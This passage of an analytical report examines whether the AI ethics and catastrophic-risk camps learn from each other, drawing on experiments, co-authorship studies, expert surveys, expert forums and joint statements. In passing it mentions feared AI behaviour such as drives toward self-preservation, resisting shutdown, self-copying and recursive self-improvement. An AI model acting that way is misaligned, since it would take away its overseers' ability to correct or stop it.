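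People in the catastrophic-risk camp consider this dismissal reckless. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue that if a superintelligent AI does threaten humanity's survival, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. They also think the remedies overlap, since rules against current harms may reduce the risk of extinction too. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

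### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Swoboda and colleagues break the ethics camp's main argument into steps. According to this argument, talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. These effects then draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing.

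Swoboda and colleagues reject most of these steps. They say that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI. Politicians have kept working on present harms. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. But they concede there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic text from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

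Their evidence about attention is weaker. They cite signs that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. Experiments can address this problem, and *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's dangers and benefits.

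People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests (*p* = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

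This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about legislators and foundations, the people the ethics camp worries about most. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but legislators have limited committee time and foundations have limited budgets. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

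The result did not reconcile the camps either. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) welcomed the finding but called the phrase "sci-fi doom", which Hoes used when announcing the study, "beyond obnoxious". In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she thinks these warnings draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. This is much the same charge as in 2023, but she was talking about companies' marketing, which Hoes and Gilardi did not test.

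The catastrophic-risk camp's behaviour has changed more. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harm that AI companion apps are already causing. The work includes a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting incidents. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give one possible reason for the shift. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, whereas concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say the results support this.

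A campaigner who follows that advice has learned about strategy, but may still think extinction is the only danger that really matters. The ethics camp could reasonably suspect that its rivals are taking up its issues to win support. FLI's work in Florida would be better evidence of a changed belief if its staff had also said what they had been wrong about.

### Two literatures that rarely meet

Famous people's arguments are a poor sample of what thousands of researchers do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research, which includes much of the catastrophic-risk camp's technical work. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far its authors engaged with the other field, and again on how far they combined the two fields' ideas. Counting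 3 and 4 as high on each scale sorts the papers into four groups.

| Group | Engages with the other field | Combines the two fields' ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | A lot | 72 |
| Critical bridging | A lot | A lot | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | A lot | Little | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total and openly confrontational ones less than 1%. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from the ethics side. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field.

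Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score doesn't show motive. Someone who writes about making image recognition robust to noise has no particular reason to discuss wrongful arrests. The scoring was also fairly subjective. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their scores, so part of the improvement came from deferring to the model. Academics may also be ruder on social media than in conference papers.

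Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured distance by who writes papers together. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics and mixed, and then sorted the authors in the same way. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Among authors with at least two papers, 1,233 had a pure safety record and 1,003 a pure ethics record. If these people had picked co-authors at random, the share would have been about

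0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 51%,

so researchers clearly prefer their own side. But another 2,328 authors, just over half, had a mixed record. The published percentages fit together only if Roytburg and Miller left these people's collaborations out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to a camp. Many researchers therefore use the vocabulary of both fields, even if few try to reconcile them.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the camps depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole network rather than from the divide. Another of their measures shows a somewhat clearer gap, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs able to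 reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Co-authorship is a demanding test of learning, since people can learn from a rival's paper without wanting to write one together. But the two studies used different methods, and both found that researchers work mostly within their own field. The typical researcher in either field has hardly any conflict with the other to learn from.

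### How informed is the conflict?

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith specified *informed* conflict, and a survey of AI experts also raises doubts about whether this conflict is informed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

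These clusters are not the ethics and catastrophic-risk camps, since a person can think AI is a tool and still worry a great deal about who owns it. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". That view would fit the ethics camp, but Field asked too little about present harms to identify the camp's members.

Field reports that 78% of respondents (77% in the detailed results) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to at least 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Many people apparently think researchers should worry about catastrophe, but less than they do now.

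In Field's paper, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the argument about resources and shutdown that came up in the 2023 forecasting project. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. The abstract overstates the ignorance by saying that only 21% had heard of the concept, but most of these experts still could not have discussed one of the catastrophic-risk camp's central arguments in any detail.

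Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. The causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. The link is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

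Field also ran a small experiment in which participants rated their beliefs before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on participants' beliefs. If ignorance were the main obstacle, one might expect a clear explanation from Stuart Russell to do more than the news article, though a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment.

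Each camp is probably ignorant of some of the other's work. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less than the other respondents about some standard machine learning concepts. The survey did not test whether they knew the basic results of the ethics literature, such as why a lender can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

The two fields also differ over what counts as evidence. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people are valuable, but they disagreed about which methods produce valid evidence. Technical researchers valued such studies less and worked with other disciplines less often. These differences are a problem for any professionalized forum, which relies on shared standards. Yet many of the technical interviewees criticised their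 own colleagues for reducing complicated harms to a single score. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that covers both safety and ethics, so their respondents are probably more open to the other side than most researchers are.

This complaint about scores may be the best place for the camps to start. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the most common theme in both fields was whether tests of AI measure what their designers claim. Ethics researchers raise this question about benchmarks, and safety researchers raise it about tools for reading a model's internal states. The camps could also study how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, some methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could test a new filter for both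 effects without having to say which matters more.

### Too hostile, too distant or divided by values

An observer who sees no learning between the camps can explain it in at least three ways, and each calls for a different kind of forum.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What a forum could do |
|---|---|---|
| Too much conflict | People read their rivals closely, but only to refute them | Let them meet in private and begin with a narrow question |
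| Too little conflict | People seldom read their rivals at all | Give them a reason to attend and a problem that affects both |
| Conflict over core values | People can state the other side's case fairly and still reject it | Set the values aside and work on secondary beliefs |

The prominent critics who argued over the pause letter seem hostile to each other, while most researchers in the two camps seem distant. Their argument about priorities is partly about deep core beliefs, such as how much future generations count. But whether one concern crowds out the other is an empirical question, and people who treat it as a matter of values miss a chance to test it.

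Researchers could distinguish these explanations more reliably by asking members of each camp to summarise the other's best argument. Most participants in the 2023 forecasting project could do this, but nobody seems to have tried it with the ethics camp.

The devil shift would make the hostility worse, but the evidence for it here is anecdotal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention two common caricatures. In one, everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist, meaning someone who gives overriding importance to the far future. In the other, ethics researchers deny that AI can do much at all. To show a devil shift, researchers would have to measure how powerful and malicious each side thinks the other is, and compare the answers with a more neutral estimate. Without that comparison, a fair suspicion can easily look like a distortion. For example, when Mitchell said the pause letter served FLI's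 supporters, the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI and Elon Musk had signed the letter.

Emotion may also keep people apart after they have understood each other. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* distinguishes policymakers who are emotionally attached to a coalition from those who promote its aims without such an attachment, and from those who rely mainly on expertise or official duty. It argues that lasting attachments can affect what people learn for years. The argument is conceptual and offers no data, but it fits parts of the AI dispute. Mitchell spoke of harms that "some of us" can't ignore, and a person who believes that humanity may soon die out is emotionally involved too. A moderator could have each side acknowledge the other's concern before the technical discussion begins.

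### A stronger common opponent

Both camps now face opponents who want little or no regulation of AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 US state legislators and a study of AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. Early proposals often won support from both parties, partly because coalitions had barely formed and legislators deferred to academics. Cooperation became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated and the debate moved from general principles to stronger rules.

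In fights over legislation, the conflict between the two camps now seems less sharp than the conflict over whether governments should impose binding rules at all. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. It would have blocked rules to prevent discrimination and catastrophe, and groups from both camps campaigned against it. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. California's SB 1047 had caused a similar split the year before, with investors and AI developers among its most powerful opponents.

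Working together could bring the ethics and catastrophic-risk camps closer to the moderate level of conflict that favours learning. It may also bring their beliefs closer, as Kammerer and Ingold found in Switzerland. But an alliance against a single bill may end with the vote. The co-authorship figures, which cover papers up to 2025, show little sign that the camps are merging. The conference where Roytburg and Miller presented their work was founded to bring the two fields together, but it still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

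The camps also disagree about who the opponent is. Bender sees the companies that warn of catastrophe as part of the problem. Many people in the catastrophic-risk camp work for those companies or see some of them as allies in getting safety laws passed. An ethics researcher who is asked to join a coalition against deregulation may therefore find that it includes an AI developer.

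## Who is invited, who accepts and who stays away

When an ethics researcher refuses to sit in the same forum as an AI developer, the people who attend will probably find it easier to agree. Someone who reads only the forum's final report may think the members persuaded each other. Selection can also hide learning, because a member who represents a company or campaign may change their mind without saying so.

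### How a forum ends up with its members

Conveners often start by inviting people they know, and a convener who wants a productive meeting may not invite the most stubborn opponents. The organisers of the 2023 forecasting project, for example, looked for participants who would collaborate well.

Governments nominate the members of some bodies and may prefer people whose views suit national policy. The panel that advises Bengio and colleagues had 31 named members in July 2025, and more than half worked for a government or an intergovernmental organisation. Nominations can also cause disputes. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine abstained from the vote on the UN's scientific panel and expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions.

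Among those invited, people who already like compromise are more likely to accept. In Koebele's study of Colorado water planning, participants who liked collaboration reported more learning. A forum of volunteers may therefore show more learning than the same forum would with a typical group of experts.

Others refuse, sometimes because they don't want to be associated with a project they distrust. In March 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti turned down a seat within days. Employees protested against another member, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. Governments can refuse too. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

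Finally, members may leave midway, and if most of those who leave are dissenters, the remaining members will look more united. Organisers can limit this effect by replacing those who leave with similar people. The European Commission kept a reserve list for its expert group on AI. Answering a parliamentary question about the group, Commissioner Breton (2022) said that the Commission chose replacements from a similar constituency whenever possible.

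### Agreement without a change of mind

Suppose 40 of the 100 experts in a field accept some claim about AI. A forum seats 20 of the 100, including 15 who already accept the claim. They meet for a year and nobody changes their mind. The forum reports that 75% of its members accept the claim. A reader who knows that only 40% of the field accepts it would expect eight supporters among 20 experts, and might conclude that seven members changed their minds during the discussion.

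If the organisers had drawn 20 names at random, they would have got 15 or more supporters only about once in 2,000 draws. But they could have got this membership without rigging the list, by inviting 50 experts in proportion to the field, 20 who accepted the claim and 30 who doubted it. If three-quarters of the supporters came but only one in six of the doubters did, the forum would again have 15 supporters and five doubters.

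Departures can also raise agreement without changing anyone's mind. A forum of 15 supporters and ten doubters has 60% agreement. If five doubters leave, agreement rises to 75%.

Organisers who did not survey members before and after the forum could at least publish how many people from each camp declined or left.

### Delegates with private doubts

The opposite mistake can occur when organisers admit rivals for balance. They might give ten seats to groups that accept the claim and ten to groups that reject it. Over the year, four of the ten opponents come to accept the claim, but each represents a trade association or a campaign and keeps to its official position. The forum is still split ten to ten in public, although a confidential survey would find that 14 members accept the claim and six reject it.

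Such a survey also needs a baseline, because the four may have privately doubted their organisations' position before they arrived. If so, they learned nothing at the forum and were merely being loyal.

Inviting people as individuals should make it easier for them to admit a change of mind, but an independent scientist still has colleagues and funders, and may be publicly known for holding a particular view.

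### The European Union's expert group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which started work in 2018, shows how several kinds of selection can affect the same forum. The Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* offered three kinds of seat. Members could serve independently in a personal capacity, represent an interest shared by several organisations, or represent a single organisation. The Commission planned for up to 30 members but appointed 52. It chose them from 500 applications, according to AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that held one of the seats.

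In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members from companies and their lobby associations, half of the group, but only four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the group was dominated by industry and had no academic expert on data protection. Breton defended the balance, saying the group had to cover research, business and law as well as ethics, and needed companies of different sizes from different sectors.

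The group's first task was to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for proposing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed restrictions on research into autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Klöver and Fanta report that industry representatives pushed to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

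The rules help explain how they could succeed. The group was supposed to decide by consensus, or by a simple majority if it voted. If everyone voted, 26 members could block a proposal but not pass one on their own. The Commission let members who lost a vote attach their reasons to the document, but not members who reluctantly joined a consensus.

Metzinger made his objections public instead. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. By "ethics washing", he meant that companies hold ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation. Yet he also considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. His seat represented the European University Association, as he and Coeckelbergh explain in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, but he still spoke freely. Bergmann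 worked for a company and still helped draft the red lines. The type of seat is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a member will behave as a delegate.

The group also argued about long-term risks, and this dispute divided academics rather than simply setting industry against ethics. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on the possibility of AI becoming independent of people or developing consciousness. Two other academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. The final text mentioned these risks only in a footnote, which recorded that some members thought them possible and many others thought them unrealistic. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls working with Metzinger on text that was later cut. The threat to leave changed the document, but the footnote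 suggests that members on both sides kept their beliefs.

Most of this account comes from members who were unhappy with the outcome. Pachl blamed the removal of the red lines on the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Some industry members may have had good arguments that the critics did not repeat. Outsiders also found it hard to check for conflicts of interest. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release members' declarations because they contained personal data.

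Dignum is one of the few people whose views can be followed through several forums. Dignum served with Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on existential risk, in the EU group and later on the UN's advisory body. In July 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised the new UN panel for giving catastrophic risk more prominence than the harms of existing systems. Dignum's priorities seem to have changed little in seven years, despite two long forums with someone from the catastrophic-risk camp. The later objection is milder, since Dignum and four co-authors asked the panel to explain its priorities, not to delete a subject. However, the co-authors may account for the difference.

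Tucker and colleagues also point out that the UN panel's emphasis matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. Without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the ranking came from the evidence or from the choice of members. Tucker and colleagues recommend balanced teams of authors, published declarations of interest and a committee that can exclude members from decisions they have a stake in.

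### One organisation that left and stayed

The digital rights organisation Access Now belonged to both the EU group and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss AI with researchers and campaigners. It stayed in the EU group despite objecting to industry's dominance. Its analyst Daniel Leufer says in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* that Access Now used its place to push for regulation and red lines.

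Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020, after about a year. In its resignation letter, it said that it had learned from conversations with its peers but had not seen the Partnership change the attitude of member companies. It also complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that members disagreed too much to produce anything useful to Access Now. It wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and didn't expect the Partnership to support one.

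This is one of the few direct statements by a member about whether its rivals learned anything. But it is a one-sided judgement from an organisation explaining why it was leaving, and company employees may have changed their minds without telling a campaign group. The resignation also left one fewer opponent of facial recognition to persuade, so any later agreement on the subject among the remaining members would be weaker evidence of learning.

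### The AI forums compared

| Forum | Who chose the members | Who was present | Who was missing | Individuals or representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | European Commission, from applications | Industry, the AI ethics camp and a few people worried about long-term risks | Academic experts on data protection | Both |
| 2023 forecasting project | Organisers, partly through referrals from the funder's staff | Sceptics and the catastrophic-risk camp | The AI ethics camp | Individuals |
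| Senate forums | The four host senators | Both camps, sceptics and industry | Few university researchers | Mostly representatives |
| California working group | The governor chose three leaders | Scholars with the concerns of both camps, and an opponent of SB 1047 | Companies and campaign groups, which could comment on the draft | Individuals |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Conveners and organisers | Mainly the catastrophic-risk camp | Sceptics such as Yann LeCun | Individuals |
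| International AI Safety Report | The chair chose the writers; governments nominated the advisory panel | Both camps and sceptics | A US nominee in 2026 | Writers as individuals; panel members as representatives |
| UN advisory body | UN Secretary-General | Both camps, industry and governments | Neither main camp | Individuals |
| UN scientific panel | Secretary-General, from applications, with a vote by the General Assembly | Both camps and industry | US government support, although two Americans joined | Individuals |

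Only the forecasting project is known to have recorded its members' beliefs at the start, so the best evidence on learning about AI risk does not cover the dispute between the two main camps.

### Can moderates take what they learn home?

A convener who wants people to learn has good reason to invite moderates. They are less likely to see their opponents as malicious, and can change a secondary belief without losing their place in a movement. But for the same reasons, they may have less influence over the colleagues who stayed away.

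Suppose the forum in the example of the 100 experts had persuaded all five of its doubters. Its members would have been unanimous, but support in the whole field would have risen only from 40% to 45%. Any further increase would depend on other doubters listening to the five, and those doubters might decide that the forum had picked weak representatives or that the five had sold out. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who ran unofficial workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, recognised this as a problem of re-entry, in which participants who grow too close to the other side can lose credibility with their own.

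Research on deliberative forums suggests a trade-off between deliberating well and having legitimacy and influence, but it does not show that inviting hardliners solves the problem. *Turning up the heat* (Hendricks, Dryzek and Hunold, 2007) uses German cases to compare forums of partisans, such as interest groups, with forums of non-partisans, such as citizens' juries. The non-partisan forums deliberated well but could lack legitimacy among outsiders and have little influence on policy. To the researchers' surprise, partisan forums could also have serious problems with legitimacy and influence. An AI forum full of prominent opponents might therefore produce neither learning nor a result that governments use.

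Unlike a moderate expert, a citizen on a jury usually has no coalition to return to. The measure of success also matters. Dryzek and Bächtiger and their co-authors studied 19 deliberative forums and found that reasoning improved in most of them. Their index measures how closely people's level of agreement about policy matches their level of agreement about the underlying considerations, so two rivals could reason better by this measure and still want different laws.

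Forums can include diverse views and still produce learning. In the aquaculture partnerships, diverse beliefs helped people learn more where trust was high. This suggests that AI forums should look for people who are firm enough in their views to be credible within their own coalition but who trust their opponents to argue honestly. Such people may be scarce, and a convener who selects them still has to account for that selection when judging the results.

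The EU has since tried separating experts from stakeholders. In June 2026, it appointed two bodies to help apply its AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who will advise on general-purpose AI and its risks, and an advisory forum with members from universities, civil society and industry. The forum has 174 members, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). Panel members should find it easier to change their minds because they don't have to defend an organisation's position. But companies and campaigners will do much of their arguing in the forum, which has more than three times as many members as the old expert group, so each will have less time to answer a rival.

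## Joint statements as changed minds or strategic positioning

Forums often end with a joint statement that everyone present can accept, and campaigners also collect signatures without holding a forum. A signature shows only what someone was willing to endorse on a particular day, though reporters tend to treat an unlikely mix of signatories as news that opponents now agree.

### Four reasons to sign

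Someone may sign a joint statement because they have learned something and now accept a claim they used to doubt, or because they agreed with it all along. They may also sign because they benefit from it, for example through a better reputation or more influence over a coming law, or because the wording is vague enough to interpret in their own way. These reasons can combine. For example, an executive who has always feared AI can also benefit from saying so.

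Readers can look for four kinds of evidence to tell the reasons apart.

| Reason for signing | Wording | Cost to the signer | Earlier statements | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned something | Specific enough to contradict an old view | Signs even if it is costly | Said the opposite | Keeps to the new view |
| Already agreed | Specific or vague | High or low | Said much the same | Carries on as before |
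| Gained from signing | Specific or vague | Lower than the benefit | May have said the opposite | Loses interest when the benefit ends |
| Read vague words their own way | Broad | Low | No clear conflict | Signers want different things when they have to act |

Suppose campaigners approach 1,000 experts, of whom 100 have recently changed their minds. A broad, harmless statement might attract 90 of those 100 and 360 of the other 900, so only 20% of the 450 signers would have changed their minds. A specific statement that could lose people money or allies might attract 60 of the 100 and 45 of the 900, raising the share to 57% of 105 signers. Even then, many of the other 45 would have always agreed with the statement, and only their earlier statements could identify them.

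### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers said they wanted to open up discussion and "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows. A scientist who privately fears extinction may keep quiet if they expect colleagues to laugh, and a long list of respected names can remove that worry. The statement could therefore change what people said in public without changing their beliefs.

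The sentence was also so broad that someone who wanted to halt AI development and someone who wanted more research grants could both sign it. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post from the day of the release, notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long dismissed such fears, so the list may mainly have separated people by what they already thought.

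Sam Altman of OpenAI had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he did not need to change his mind before signing. Hinton had changed his mind, telling reporters earlier that May that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was decades away, mainly because of what recent language models could do. His interviews are good evidence of learning, and his signature adds little further evidence.

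The signatures were a poor guide to which laws the companies would support. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that regulation should be federal. In 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. A person can fear extinction and still think a particular law is a bad remedy, so this record does not prove that he signed in bad faith.

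The industry's position shifted again in September 2026, when the four biggest AI developers all endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The four companies probably did not all independently reconsider the evidence that day. Once one company had backed a slowdown, its rivals risked looking reckless if they stayed silent.

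However, some later actions required the companies to give something up. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also put off its stock market listing for that year and paused training of its most advanced models. These actions are better evidence of a changed belief than the 2023 signatures, especially for Altman, who had opposed compulsory approval a year earlier.

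The companies may also have gained from their warnings. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites analysts and former government evaluators who think the companies wanted public favour and influence over their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years. If so, its leaders already held these views. Altman's shift came after a series of security incidents and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, so these events are more likely to have caused it than a rival's arguments.

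### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Malo Bourgon, who attended the Senate session on doomsday scenarios, and Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias. A planning committee drafted the text from earlier research agendas and revised it after several rounds of comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) lists the participants as contributors in their individual capacities. As with the International AI Safety Report, contributors do not necessarily endorse every sentence.

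The committee avoided several likely arguments. It left out policy research and defined disputed terms such as "artificial general intelligence" without claiming that its definitions were better than others. The text also covers a wide range of research topics, so contributors could accept each other's preferred topics without giving up their own.

Song and colleagues also emphasise "areas of mutual interest", where companies can share safety research without losing much competitive advantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety. This is a sensible way to get rivals to cooperate, but it makes their agreement weak evidence of learning, because the organisers were looking for subjects on which rivals could agree without giving up much.

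A second conference in May 2026 produced a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which turned societal resilience from a subsection into one of four main areas of research. The stated reason was that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough, though the change could look like a concession to sceptics because Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for resilience in 2025.

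### Red lines without a list

In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, more than 300 prominent people asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but did not say what the limits should be. The organisers say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and give examples ranging from mass surveillance and chatbots that pose as people to AI that copies itself.

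At least 13 of the signatories had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Kate Crawford, a scholar known for criticizing AI's harm to workers and the environment, is a more surprising signatory. But the text's warnings include mass unemployment and human rights violations as well as loss of human control, so she could support it without becoming more worried about extinction.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed the call for red lines. In July 2026, he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. This request is narrower than the call for red lines and closer to his employer's own plans. His two signatures suggest that he holds a stable belief, but they don't suggest that he acquired it recently.

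Governments and companies have also found it easier to endorse the general idea than to set limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing that September. In November, six countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration in Paris. The summary of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which hardly anyone would oppose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the two groups behind the red lines campaign, said the declaration lacked teeth. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations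 to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General was still urging countries to do so later that month.

In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the campaign's organisers and a third group later urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Support for this more specific request would be more informative, especially from people at companies that are trying to automate their own research.

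### A prohibition with several meanings

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes a mixed group of signatories that also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

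AI companies had more to lose by endorsing this statement than the one in 2023. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the warning about extinction, but none was among the initial signatories of the call for a prohibition. They may have thought a prohibition was bad policy, or they may have been willing to endorse a warning only if it didn't restrict their main project.

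Those who did sign understood the text in different ways. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Russell says the text is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark says experts want to ban superintelligence. Bengio discusses what scientists must do "to safely advance" towards superintelligence, but the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it completely unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. If scientists one day agreed that they could build superintelligence safely, Bengio might be ready to lift the prohibition over Harari's objections.

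### Agreeing on what to do but not why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of arrangement an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on an action or a rule without settling the principles behind it. Judges do this when they support the same verdict for different reasons. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is another example, since its drafters agreed on a list of rights but not on a philosophy to justify them.

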